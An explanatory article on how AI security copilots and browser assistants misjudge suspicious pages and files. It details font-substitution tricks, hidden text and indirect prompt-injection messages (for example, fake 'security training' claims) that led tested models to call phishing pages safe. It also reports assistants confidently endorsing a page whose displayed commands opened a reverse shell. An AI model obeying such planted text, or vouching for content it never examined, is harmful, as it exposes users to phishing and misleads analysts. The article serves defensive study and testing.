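# Risks of AI copilots and browser assistants in enterprise security work

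## How AI assistants are used in security work and what they read

AI copilots and browser assistants use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions about material that a person or another program gives them. In enterprise security, they are usually asked whether something is dangerous, such as a reported email, a web page, a line in a log or an alert from a monitoring system. The assistant returns an AI verdict, a stated judgement such as "safe", "malicious" or "no action needed", and someone then closes the case or investigates further. This becomes risky when the assistant examined less than that person assumes. Many assistants read only extracted text, not what appears on the screen, and in an attack the attacker supplies much of that text.

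### The security operations centre

Larger organisations give this work to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors their systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe the roles in a SOC in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Analysts monitor the network and its machines and examine alerts, while engineers maintain the detection systems. Red teamers attack the organisation's own defences to find blind spots, and a manager or chief information security officer oversees the operation. Some organisations run their own SOC and others buy the service from a provider. The help desk is usually outside the SOC, but it is often the first to hear about a strange email.

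The SOC's main source of evidence is its security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from across the organisation (sign-ins, firewall traffic, programs starting on laptops and servers), puts them into a common format and raises an alert when a pattern looks suspicious. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke et al., 2025) explains that early SIEMs relied on fixed rules, known malware signatures and keyword matching. Such rules can recognise repeated password guessing, but they miss new techniques and raise many false alarms. Vendors now sell the SIEM together with the tools that act on its alerts. Microsoft announced in *Ignite 2026* (2026) that its Defender suite would include the full range of SIEM functions, partly in preview, and could standardise records on arrival, so that analysts and AI agents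 query the same data.

Suppose an account fails to sign in twenty times and then succeeds from a country where the company has no staff. The log records these events, a rule matches them, and the SIEM adds an alert to the queue. An analyst then triages the alert, first deciding whether to close it as harmless or investigate further. If the account's owner was on holiday and had forgotten a password, the analyst records that and closes the alert. Otherwise, the analyst collects related events, locks the account, works out what the intruder reached, and closes the incident once the repairs are complete. A reported email follows much the same process, because the "report" button in the employee's mail program also creates an alert.

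Triage is attractive to automate because of the volume of alerts and reported emails. Mohsin and colleagues repeat a survey figure of 4,484 alerts a day per SOC team, of which analysts ignore 67%. These second-hand numbers are rough. The same paper puts the share of false alarms at "up to 99%" in one place and at as much as 80% in another. The usual figure for reported emails comes from Microsoft. While launching a product to check these emails in place of analysts, the company claimed that 90% of those employees report as phishing are harmless and that an analyst may need up to 30 minutes to establish this for each one, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025).

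### Copilots, browser assistants and chatbots

A security copilot sits inside the tools that analysts already use. The best-known example, Microsoft Security Copilot, is available as a standalone service and within products such as Defender, Sentinel (Microsoft's SIEM) and Intune (Microsoft's device manager), with plugins that connect it to other security products. When an analyst opens an incident in Defender, the copilot automatically summarises it, according to Microsoft's training material. It also proposes responses, explains scripts that attackers have disguised, and summarises the condition of an affected device, according to the product documentation. An analyst may therefore read the assistant's account of an incident before seeing any of the evidence.

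Microsoft also sells agents, which work through a queue without waiting for a prompt. The Phishing Triage Agent starts when an employee reports an email. In the process Microsoft documented as of May 2026, the agent assigns the alert to itself, examines the message and writes an explanation of its verdict. It closes the alert if it judges the report a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious. Analysts can overturn a verdict and save their correction as a "lesson", which the agent applies to similar emails later. Microsoft has since extended the agent, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts, including password spraying (trying a few common passwords against many accounts).

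Under this arrangement, every email that the agent labels malicious goes to an analyst for review. Emails that it wrongly closes stay on record with an explanation, but someone has to look for them.

In November 2026 Microsoft released Perception, a system of cooperating agents. Microsoft describes Security Copilot as "AI that assists" and Perception as "AI that acts". The agents available at launch include four for defence, as Kovacs reported in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (2026). These sort alerts, investigate attacks, write detection rules and apply threat intelligence. Microsoft (2026) says the triage agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, but that figure doesn't show how many of them it handles correctly. High-impact actions always need a person's approval, and customers decide which others do, according to Business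 Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026). Closing an alert may not seem like a high-impact action, but it is one if the attack was real. CrowdStrike, Google and SentinelOne also sell assistants for their own security platforms.

Browser assistants such as Copilot in Microsoft Edge and Gemini in Google Chrome answer questions about the page a user has open. Their makers promote them mainly for summaries and everyday tasks rather than security work. But an employee who wonders whether a page is genuine can open one with a click, and so can the help-desk worker who takes the employee's call.

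A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini in its own window, has the least information about the case. It usually has no connection to the SIEM and no record of what is normal in the organisation, so it depends on what somebody pastes in. Analysts use it this way to find out what an unfamiliar command does, for example. The person who chooses the excerpt may leave out relevant information without noticing.

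Organisations can also build their own workflows. *Automating Phishing Email Triage with Microsoft Security Copilot* (craigfreyman-msft, 2025) describes one that a customer can set up in under ten minutes. It sorts reported emails into three categories: harmless or junk, suspicious, and phishing. It does this mainly by judging the email's intent, without the traditional technical traces of an attack, such as known bad addresses. Whoever sets up the workflow decides what the model reads.

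### One suspicious page, from report to decision

Suppose an employee in accounts receives an email about an unpaid invoice. A link in it opens a page that looks like the company's sign-in page. She is suspicious and calls the help desk, where a worker gives the page's address to an AI assistant and asks whether the page is safe.

A chatbot with a browsing tool typically fetches a web page through its vendor's servers, while a browser assistant can use the copy already open in the user's tab. The two copies may differ. For example, a phishing site can show its false sign-in form to visitors from the target's country and a harmless page to visitors from a data centre, a trick known as cloaking.

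The page arrives as code that mixes words with layout instructions, fonts, scripts and the addresses of images. A text-only tool discards most of this code and judges the content from the extracted text, without ever examining the finished page. The sign-in page might be reduced to "Sign in", "Email address", "Forgotten your password?" and "Next". The company's logo, which made the page convincing to the employee, is lost because it was an image. The tool may also cut off the text of a long page at some limit.

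These few words enter the model's context, the text from which it produces an answer. The context already contains the vendor's standing instructions, the help-desk worker's question and usually the page's address. The model might reply that the page "appears to be a standard login form" with no obvious malicious content. That is a fair description of the four short phrases, but it is wrong about the page.

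Based on the reply, the worker can tell her colleague to carry on, or block the address, reset the password and pass the case to the SOC. The reply looks much the same whether the assistant compared the page with the genuine one, followed every redirect, or read only a dozen words.

### What the assistant receives

Text extraction is only one way to present a page to a model. The alternatives differ in what they preserve.

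| Input | What the assistant receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| DOM text | The text in the page's underlying document structure, before the browser draws it | Logos, images and layout, and whether a person can see a given word at all |
| Accessibility tree | The browser's outline of headings, links, buttons and form fields, intended for screen readers | Appearance, and any difference between a button's visible wording and the label its author gave it |
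| Screenshot | A picture of the rendered page, with fonts, styles and images in place | Content further down the page, and the real address behind a link |
| Full rendering | The page running in an isolated browser, including scripts, redirects and downloads as well as the picture | Behaviour that the page withholds when it detects an automated visitor |

DOM text is quick to process and takes little computing, which explains much of its appeal. It works well for summarising a news article. Its weakness in security work is that the page's author, who may be the attacker, controls how the stored text relates to the rendered page. A custom font, for instance, can make the browser draw different letters from the ones in the underlying text. A screenshot avoids that problem but has others. For example, it doesn't show where a link labelled with a bank's name leads. Full rendering provides the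 most evidence but takes the most time and computing.

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent combines several of these inputs. According to Microsoft, it analyses the email's contents and screenshots of emails and linked pages, and it uses "detonation", which means opening a link or file in isolation and watching what it does. The agent can also check threat intelligence and search the organisation's other security data. The newer cloud alerts often have no page to screenshot. The alert types Microsoft lists concern encoded commands, suspicious scripts and tampering with logs, so the evidence is largely text, and an intruder may have typed some of it.

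Browser assistants and chatbots are harder to classify because their input can change with the task. A browser assistant may use the accessibility tree or a screenshot to find the buttons when filling in a form, but answer a question about the same page from its text alone. A chatbot that can read images will examine a screenshot if the user uploads one, and otherwise has only the pasted text. A product's ability to process images is therefore weak evidence that it examined one before giving a particular verdict.

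### Instructions inside the evidence

A language model cannot reliably distinguish the material it is analyzing from the instructions it should follow. An ordinary program keeps code and data separate, so it treats a sentence in a customer's address field only as data. A language model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's question and the suspicious page as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model to distrust what follows, which helps, but the model still interprets all the text by the same process. Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places instructions in material that the model will read, and the model treats them as commands. For example, a phishing page might contain a line telling AI assistants to describe the page as verified. The attack is called indirect because the instructions come from the material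 rather than from a user typing them into the chat. An honest user can therefore trigger it by asking a sensible question, and the attacker never needs access to the assistant. Images carry the same risk, since a model that can read a screenshot can also read an instruction in it.

### Counting the errors

A false positive occurs when the assistant judges harmless activity to be an attack, and a false negative occurs when it judges a real attack to be harmless. Recall is the share of real attacks that it detects.

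In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reported emails, 100 are phishing and 900 are harmless, in line with Microsoft's estimate. If an assistant flags 90 of the phishing emails and 45 of the harmless ones, it produces 10 false negatives and 45 false positives. Its recall is 90%, because it flags 90 of the 100 phishing emails, and 945 of its 1,000 verdicts are correct.

At 30 minutes each, the 900 harmless emails would have taken analysts 450 hours to review, while the 45 false positives took under 23. But the 10 missed attacks are now among 865 closed emails, or about one in every 87. An analyst who checks 50 of the closed emails at random will more often than not find no attack. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because an assistant that closed all 1,000 reports unread would be right 90% of the time with a recall of zero.

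Claims about AI triage often cover false positives but not missed attacks. In Help Net Security's *Bringing AI into the SOC means watching for shadow AI* (2026), Vince Stoffer of Corelight, a network security vendor, says that users of AI triage report faster work and fewer false positives. A tool could produce that result by judging alerts better or by closing more alerts of every kind, including real attacks. The SOC practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had begun to worry more about missed attacks as they handed work to language models.

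The terminology can also be confusing. In Microsoft's system, the agent labels an alert "False Positive" when it considers the alert a false alarm, so putting that label on a real phishing email is a false negative.

### Where the process can fail

The help-desk case could go wrong in the input, in the model's judgement or in the person's response.

An assistant's input is inadequate when it lacks the decisive evidence. Text extraction may drop a page's logo, the site may serve the assistant a harmless copy, or the assistant may read text that differs from what the employee sees. A more capable model helps little in these cases because it would receive the same input.

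Judgement fails when the model receives the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The model may simply make a mistake, or an attacker may have caused the error by planting an instruction or a false reassurance, such as a note in a script that describes it as routine maintenance. Adding inputs can make this worse, since each new source gives attackers another place to plant such text.

The last failure is the person's over-reliance on the AI, which means accepting a verdict that they could and should have found to be wrong. The help-desk worker had a fair chance to catch this error because the page's address was in front of her. People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct warning. Microsoft's *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, a 2025 brochure that promotes Security Copilot for faster response, includes a footnote instructing customers to check AI output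 for accuracy. Checking takes time, which customers bought the product to save, and when an agent closes the alert by itself, there may be nobody at this stage to check.

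## When the screen shows something other than the text the assistant reads

A web page stores its text as numeric codes, and a font supplies the shapes that the browser draws for them. An assistant that reads only DOM text does not receive those shapes. On most pages this makes no difference, because nearly every font draws the letter that each code represents. But browsers do not enforce that match, and a page's author can supply the font as well as the text.

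### How a font connects characters to shapes

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number. Capital A is 65 and capital B is 66. To draw an A, the browser looks up 65 in the character map, a table in the font file that matches numbers to glyphs. A glyph is the outline of a shape, which the browser fills in on the screen. Copying, searching and text extraction use only the numbers, so the font has no effect on them.

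Suppose someone makes a font that draws each letter as the one before it in the alphabet. Its outlines are ordinary, but its character map assigns the outline shaped like A to the letter B, the outline shaped like B to C, and so on. If the page's author types "UIJT JT GJOF", the browser draws "THIS IS FINE", but a text-only tool still receives "UIJT JT GJOF". The font also garbles ordinary text, so a stored "FINE" appears on the screen as "EHMD".

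The browser is working correctly in this example. A font can map any character code to any shape, which lets fonts support many scripts and lets icon fonts draw a magnifying glass or a shopping basket in place of a letter. Attackers can also use this feature to hide text. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of language models that review scientific papers, tested several attacks, including one that used a changed character map to hide instructions from human readers.

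Phishing gangs used font substitution years before AI assistants became common. Proofpoint's *Phishing template uses fake fonts to decode content and evade detection* describes a ready-made phishing page, first seen in May 2018, that imitated a large US bank. Its source code held scrambled letters, which an embedded font displayed as readable text. Anyone who copied and pasted that text got the scrambled letters. Sapaden, Dalla and colleagues, in *Phishing Campaign Leverages WOFF Obfuscation and Telegram Channels for Communication*, describe the same trick on fake DHL parcel-tracking pages, found at more than 100 addresses from December 2020. They concluded that the criminals wanted to evade security products that search a page's code for fixed text patterns.

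Those pages had an obvious weakness, because a bank's website full of gibberish is itself suspicious. Proofpoint, which sells email security, thought automated systems could easily decode its example. A more convincing page would also give the scanner something harmless to read.

### A page that eleven assistants called harmless

LayerX, a company that sells browser security, built such a page. Most of its stored text was readable fan fiction about a video game, and a small part was a block of apparently random characters. A custom font swapped the letter shapes, so this block appeared as plain English and the fan fiction as nonsense. The page's styling code shrank the fan fiction to one pixel high, matched its colour to the background, and displayed the block in large green letters. The page used no JavaScript and exploited no flaw in the browser.

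A visitor saw a message about the game BioShock that promised an "easter egg" (a hidden extra) for typing certain commands into their computer. The commands would have opened a reverse shell, which lets an attacker control the computer remotely. A text-only assistant received the fan fiction and the random block. Without the font, the block looked like unimportant encoded data.

In December 2025 LayerX asked 11 assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Dia, Fellou, Genspark, Leo and Sigma. None detected the instructions, and all told the user that the page posed no security concern. In many cases, according to LayerX, the assistant even encouraged the user to follow the steps. Questions LayerX designed to draw attention to the trick did not help.

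This result was likely because LayerX tested only "non-agentic" assistants, which it defines as tools that fetch and parse a page's code without fully rendering it or analysing its fonts. Such tools have no direct way to see the message. The more damaging finding is that all 11 answered confidently anyway, when any of them could have said that it had not seen the page as displayed.

LayerX does not report how many times it asked each assistant or which model versions answered. It also does not report testing a control page with the same commands in ordinary text, which would show how much of the failure was due to the font. LayerX, which sells browser protection, claims in its announcement that a custom font can compromise "every AI system in the market", but it tested 11 assistants of one kind and no security copilots.

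Agents may also be vulnerable, despite the restriction to non-agentic tools. Browser Use, a web agent described in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), opens pages in a real browser but parses their HTML to tell the model what they contain. Such an agent can display the malicious message while passing only the fan fiction to the model.

The attack also has a practical weakness, because copying the command from LayerX's page would produce random characters, just as copying text did on the fake bank page in 2018. *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026), from the security vendor Malwarebytes, compares the attack to ClickFix, a scam in which criminals persuade people to infect their own computers by running a command. It advises users to paste the exact command into the assistant instead of asking about the page. On LayerX's page, they would have to retype the command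 or send a screenshot, and either would let the assistant judge the real instruction. Text that turns to gibberish when pasted is also a good reason to stop.

### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have published an independent test of LayerX's page, and Malwarebytes reported the finding without running its own test. The closest comparison is *Noroboto*, in which the legal software vendor Tritium describes working with a group called LegalQuants in 2026 to embed deceptive fonts in Word and PDF documents.

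Tritium began by scrambling a whole document. ChatGPT 5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved it as a simple substitution cipher. It also found the original letter names, which the team had left in the font file by mistake. Tritium then removed the names and gave each letter four possible codes, chosen at random. When run as agents with extended reasoning, the strongest models still recovered the text by rendering the document and applying optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of text into text.

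The agents did much worse when the stored text looked normal. Tritium made a contract that displayed "Maryland" as the state whose law applied but stored "Delaware". Every platform it tested reported Delaware when given the Word file, and most did so with the PDF. Tritium hypothesizes that an agent uses resource-intensive tools when the text is unreadable and otherwise accepts the text as stored. This fits both results, but Tritium doesn't say how many platforms it tested or how many trials it ran.

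LayerX's page falls between these two cases because it has a lot of readable text and one block that makes no sense. A current agent might decode the block, or it might ignore it as the assistants did in 2025. Tritium's results suggest that an attacker could make the attack more likely to work by replacing the random block with ordinary-looking words.

### Images, QR codes and attachments

Custom fonts are an unusual way to keep words out of the extracted text. Images do the same with no special effort. The logo on the false sign-in page is one example, and a phishing email can consist entirely of a picture of the message. OCR can't read a QR code, which stores a web address as a pattern of squares and contains no letters. The tool has to decode the pattern and then examine the page it links to. The person usually scans the code with a phone, which the employer may not monitor.

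The best measurements of this mismatch are for attachments. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files for use by language models. Each of 12 kinds of visible content was missing from at least one program's output. In Word files, these included headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Several programs also missed chart text in spreadsheets. Of 1,000 real Word documents that Li sampled, 56% had text in a footer and 12% had a text box.

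Extraction can also change the meaning of the text it keeps. Excel may store 1,000,000 but display $1,000 because the cell's format shows values in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number. Li used differences like this to make five deceptive documents and gave them to eight products in October 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot and four coding agents. Each product received each document ten times, with an ordinary request, such as to summarise it.

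| Change to the document | What a person sees | What the extracted text conveys | Trials in which the product was misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence | A report that mentions no security certification | The supplier has a security certification | 65% |
| Limit placed in a footer | A maximum pressure of 80 psi | No pressure limit | 58% |
| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Order of text boxes | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |
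| Hidden prefix | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |

In 64% of the 400 trials, the product adopted the false reading without noting any discrepancy. Failure rates depended heavily on how each product opened the file. Google's Gemini chatbot failed every trial, while Google's coding agent, Antigravity, failed 22%. Anthropic's Claude chatbot failed 80%, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, failed 24%. Antigravity and Claude Code unpacked the file and inspected its parts instead of relying on a standard extractor.

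Li tested this explanation by asking each model the same question and changing only the text. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 always gave the false answer when they received the misleading extraction and the correct answer when they received a clean version. Li also tested Notion, a document application with a choice of models. There, Grok 4.6 resisted all 50 attempts because it also examined a picture of the finished document, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used only the extracted text and failed all 50.

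PDF files have the same weakness for a different reason. A PDF can contain instructions for drawing a letter and a separate table that identifies the letter for other software. The table supports searching and screen readers, but nothing requires it to match the drawing. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) built test files around 25 such discrepancies and submitted them to seven commercial AI services. Each service was susceptible to between 12 and 21 of them. Liu and Ming used a lenient standard, counting a discrepancy as successful if it worked in at least one of ten attempts, but most of the successful ones worked in at least eight. When they removed the discrepancies and kept everything else, none of 1,260 runs produced the false answer.

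These results are relevant to triage because an attachment to a reported email may pass through the same kind of extraction. But they don't give a rate of missed attacks, because the products were asked for summaries and facts, not for a judgment on whether a file was dangerous. Li's five scenarios are also based on a small number of documents.

### Whether this is a vulnerability

LayerX reported its findings to seven companies in mid-December 2025 and later published their replies.

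| Company | Outcome | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report on 17 December and opened a case | None published; LayerX says Microsoft fully addressed the problem |
| Google | Accepted it on 17 December as high priority, then closed it on 27 January 2026 | No scenario with significant harm to users, and too much reliance on social engineering |
| OpenAI | Closed it on 17 December | Too little impact to qualify, under the programme's list of exclusions |
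| Anthropic | Closed it on 16 December | The programme excludes social engineering and the content of model responses |
| Perplexity | Closed it on 17 December | A known limitation of language models that read web content |
| xAI | Closed it on 17 December | The programme excludes problems with models |
| Dia | Closed it on 16 December | Misleading answers count only if the assistant also steals data or acts without permission |

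The companies that rejected the report have a reasonable case for treating social engineering, which means deceiving people, separately from breaking into software. Programmes that reward security reports normally look for a broken boundary, such as stolen data or code that runs without permission. Here the assistant took no action on the user's computer, and the attack succeeded only if a person typed a strange command. Perplexity compared this to a user following bad advice on any website. Language models give wrong answers for many reasons, and a security team that treated each one as a vulnerability would have little time for reports of actual break-ins. On this view, the font trick shows a product limitation that developers might fix in the ordinary way.

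The case for LayerX's position is that a person who asks whether a page is safe already has doubts about it, and the assistant's answer may remove those doubts, the only thing that would have stopped the attack. Ordinary model errors are partly a matter of luck, but here the attacker can produce the wrong answer reliably by testing the page against popular assistants before sending it to thousands of people. In comparing this to bad advice on a website, Perplexity overlooks that the user had asked the assistant for a second opinion on exactly that advice.

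A company may be right that a report is out of scope for its reward programme even if the assistant's answer was unacceptable, and Perplexity practically concedes the behaviour in its reply. For a browser assistant that mostly summarises articles, "known limitation" may be a fair description, provided that users know about it too. That description is much harder to defend for a product that an organisation bought to judge suspicious pages, since an attacker can defeat the product's main function by changing a font.

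Microsoft treated the problem as a security matter, but LayerX doesn't describe the fix, so it is unclear whether Copilot now looks at rendered pages, detects unusual fonts or merely recognises this kind of demonstration. LayerX also suggests that Google closed the report because a fix would take too much effort, but offers no evidence for this.

### Comparing the rendered page with its text

LayerX's main proposal is for the tool to read the page twice, first by extracting the DOM text and then by rendering the page with its fonts and reading the words in the image. If the two texts differ substantially, the tool treats the page as suspicious.

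A simple way to compare the two texts is word overlap, the number of distinct words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. In the earlier example, the DOM text contains UIJT, JT and GJOF, while the rendered page shows THIS, IS and FINE. None of the six distinct words appears in both, so the overlap is 0%. With an ordinary font, both texts would contain the same three words and the overlap would be 100%.

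A harmless page can also have an alarmingly low overlap. Suppose it stores 400 distinct words but shows only 40 because the rest are in closed menus. The overlap is 40 out of 400, or 10%. The tool could instead measure the share of *visible* words that appear in the DOM text. The harmless page would then score 40 out of 40, and the example with the changed font would score 0 out of 3. But this measure would miss hidden sentences because it ignores text that appears only in the DOM.

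Pages with many images cause false alarms under either measure. If a shop's page displays 10 words as text and another 30 inside advertising images, only a quarter of its visible words are in the DOM text. Icon fonts cause smaller errors. Some store the word "search" but draw a magnifying glass, so the word doesn't appear on the screen, and OCR may misread the icon as a letter. OCR also makes mistakes with ordinary text. *vWitness* (2020), an earlier system for checking web pages by computer vision, failed to recognise a language menu on Facebook and the words "The invisible man" inside a picture. The same page could also show different advertisements or background images in different browsers.

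Some ordinary websites use the attacker's technique too, presumably to discourage automated copying. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes a web agent that works mainly from screenshots, reports sites that use custom fonts to hide digits. On one site, the font affected only 3.5% of a line, but that part was the value the agent needed. WebFovea's text-reading tool replaces such characters with question marks and reports how many it replaced, which at least signals to the model that something is missing.

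A high overlap score can be just as misleading. If each version of Tritium's contract had 1,000 distinct words, and the only difference was that one said "Maryland" and the other "Delaware", they would share 999 of 1,001 words, an overlap of 99.8%. "Contractor indemnifies Client" and "Client indemnifies Contractor" have an overlap of 100%. Word overlap suits LayerX's page because the attack replaced everything on the screen. A tool looking for small changes also has to compare word order and give more weight to names, amounts and web addresses.

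Developers can also inspect the font directly. Tritium draws each letter and digit in an embedded font, runs OCR on the result and flags the font if any character comes out wrong. If the OCR is accurate, this check would catch the shifted alphabet in the example, or a font that swaps a single pair of letters. It would probably flag icon fonts too, and Tritium's prototype covers only unaccented letters and digits. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) instead looks for text that the page's styling has made transparent or extremely small. That could catch the one-pixel fan fiction, but it would miss a deceptive font at a normal size.

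The comparison can use a second model instead of a formula. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a check in which an independent vision model compares the DOM with what another model found on the screen, to catch disguised buttons and invisible overlays. Attackers who control the code of a banner advertisement can get past this check by rewriting the advertisement's part of the DOM.

LayerX gives no figures for how well its proposal works or how many harmless pages it would flag, but results for documents offer some guidance. Li built a checker that uses a file's formatting rules to work out what a person would see, and renders only what those rules don't settle. It flagged 5 of 193 harmless Office files, or 2.6%. At that rate, 900 harmless attachments would produce about 23 false alarms. Liu and Ming's scanner reported serious font problems in 0.24% of PDFs from the web but 6.81%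 of academic papers, whose typesetting software often omits the table used to extract text. They inspected 30 of the flagged files and found them all harmless.

Both studies also measured how long rendering takes, though neither timed web pages. Li's static check took about half a millisecond per document, while rendering a document with two programs and reading the pictures took about 12 seconds. Liu and Ming's scan took under 0.3 seconds, while rendering with OCR took more than 20 seconds.

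Vendors can save money by rendering only selected material, but attackers may learn the selection rule. *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of sensitive data behind publicly listed links, ran OCR mainly on pages with very little readable text. That rule is sensible for pages made of images, but it would have skipped LayerX's fan fiction, which had plenty of readable text. Attackers may also be able to avoid rendering by adding pages to a file. When Liu and Ming uploaded PDFs to Gemini's web chat, none of the 25 discrepancies worked in files of up to 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of them did, apparently because the service had switched from reading images of the pages to extracting their text.

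The time it takes to render a page is easier to justify for a security question than for an everyday summary, because a help-desk worker with a suspicious page can wait 20 seconds. Cloaking can still defeat a scanner that renders pages. The fake DHL pages returned an error to visitors whose network names suggested Google or the security company Barracuda, so a scanner on one of those networks would have rendered only the error.

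LayerX's last recommendation, which takes almost no effort to adopt, is that an assistant should avoid strong claims, such as that a page is safe, if it cannot render the page, analyse its fonts and compare the visible text with the DOM. It could say instead that it found nothing harmful in the page's text but had not seen the page as displayed. For this to work, the vendor has to tell the model how the page reached it, because a model that receives a few paragraphs of text may be unable to detect what the extraction left out. Users need this information too, but Gemini gave no sign that it was handling the 120-page file differently from the shorter ones.

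## Hidden instructions that only the assistant reads

Attackers can also do the reverse and give an assistant text that no person sees. In the help-desk example, the attacker could add a sentence to the false sign-in page, in white text on a white background, claiming that the page is part of the company's annual phishing exercise. The employee would see the same logo and form as before, but the help-desk worker's assistant would read an innocent explanation.

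Some hidden text is a direct instruction to the model, such as to report the page as safe. Other hidden text, like the sentence about the phishing exercise, is a false statement that leads the model to the wrong conclusion.

### Where attackers put the text

A web page contains words and, separately, rules for displaying them. These rules can give a sentence the same colour as its background, make it transparent, shrink it almost to nothing, move it far off the screen, cover it with a picture or prevent the browser from displaying it at all. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists nine ways of hiding text, eight of which work in both PDF files and web pages.

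Text extraction passes hidden words to the model because it keeps the characters and discards their colour, size and position. A white sentence one pixel high reaches the model in the same form as the headline. To skip everything that a person can't see, an extractor would first have to work out how the page looks, which text extraction avoids. Some tools do skip the obvious cases. Murray notes that a common PDF extractor ignores text on a layer that is switched off in the file, although ChatGPT could still read that text.

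Attackers can also hide instructions in text that doesn't appear on the page, such as code comments, which are notes for programmers, and metadata, which describes the page to search engines and other software. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) used both to attack phishing detectors. A tool that gives the model the page's code includes this text, and a tool that adds the page's title and description to the extracted words may also include it.

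A web page's title is useful to attackers because a browser tab shows only the beginning of it. Koide and colleagues pushed a message out of view by putting blank characters in front of it. Browsers merge ordinary spaces into one, but they keep several other Unicode blanks, such as the wide "em space" and an empty Braille pattern. Unicode also has characters with no width, which can carry a message without changing what a person sees.

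A font can also hide an instruction by displaying the stored text as harmless words or blank space. The font on LayerX's page did the reverse, displaying stored nonsense as a readable message.

Extraction can also remove clues that would help a model distrust the text, such as an instruction's odd placement inside a comment. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected instructions that website owners and users had aimed at AI systems. They then ran 5,200 trials with 13 models to test whether such instructions would disrupt a summary. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, compared with 0.2% to 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

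### Instructions in altered fonts

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used altered fonts to disguise instructions in web pages and PDF files. The instructions were meant to steer the model's answer towards a company's slogan or a political viewpoint.

In PDF files, the slogan attack succeeded in 70% of trials and the political one in 63%. On web pages the rates were 47% and 20%, possibly because the surrounding code interfered. Instructions near the top of a document worked better than those near the bottom, and repeating an instruction raised the success rate from 10% to as much as 50%. Xiong and colleagues also tried to make a model email a user's personal details to an attacker.

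GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable model, at 77% for slogans and 80% for politics. The older Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet had rates of 50% and 39%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that more advanced models may be easier to attack, but the models they compare come from two companies with different training methods. The percentages are consistent with only about 30 trials each, and all the models are now old.

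The antivirus result is less likely to be out of date. None of the 60 products tested flagged the altered fonts. Antivirus software mainly looks for malicious code, and a font can display the wrong letters without containing any.

### Phishing detectors that also see the page

Koide and colleagues at the Japanese telecommunications group NTT and Tokyo Metropolitan University ran the test closest to the help desk's task. They made imitation login pages for ten brands, including Microsoft, Amazon and WhatsApp, and put each of 25 messages in eight places, producing 2,000 pages. Each model received a page's code, screenshot and web address, and had to decide whether the page was phishing.

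The phishing pages should have been easy to recognise, because their addresses were random letters followed by ".com". All four models identified every page correctly before the researchers added the messages. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model returned anything except a valid verdict of phishing, including a refusal or an unreadable answer.

They repeated the test with 25 real phishing sites, from which they made 225 altered pages. The table compares a simple prompt with InjectDefuser, the researchers' own defence.

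| Model | Imitation pages, simple prompt | Imitation pages, InjectDefuser | Real phishing pages, simple prompt | Real phishing pages, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 20.4% |

InjectDefuser marks the start and end of the untrusted page with codes that an attacker can't predict, and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. It can also give the model a list of the brand's real domains, and it checks that the answer has the required form. A more detailed prompt without these measures was unreliable. On the imitation pages, that prompt reduced attackers' success rate against GPT-5 to 10.1% but raised it against Grok 4 Fast to 76.2%.

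The most effective messages gave a false explanation for the page, such as the claim that a university had built it for security training. With the simple prompt, these messages succeeded on 58.3% of pages with GPT-5 and 97.3% with Grok 4 Fast. The explanation is plausible because organisations do build fake login pages for training, and a model that sees only the page cannot check it.

Other messages disrupted the format of the model's answer rather than its judgment. One instructed the model to answer as a police dog and to bark in place of "true" or "false". In several cases the model's explanation still listed signs of phishing, but the next program couldn't use the answer. If the software sends unreadable verdicts to an analyst, the attack causes a delay, but if it treats them as "no threat found", the phishing page gets through.

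Models given screenshots are still vulnerable. Text in the page's code generally worked best, but tiny or faint text on the screen also worked, and models with better vision were more likely to read it. In a smaller test, models used screenshots of 40 pages with faint text to decide whether each page asked for a password. The attack succeeded on 20% of the pages with GPT-5 and 25% with Llama 4, but only 2.5% with Gemma 3, the lightest model.

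Comparing a page's rendered text with its extracted text can also miss faint instructions. If OCR can read a pale grey sentence that a person would overlook, the sentence appears in both versions and the tool finds no discrepancy. Koide and colleagues did not test whether people would notice their faint text, so some of it may have been more noticeable than they intended.

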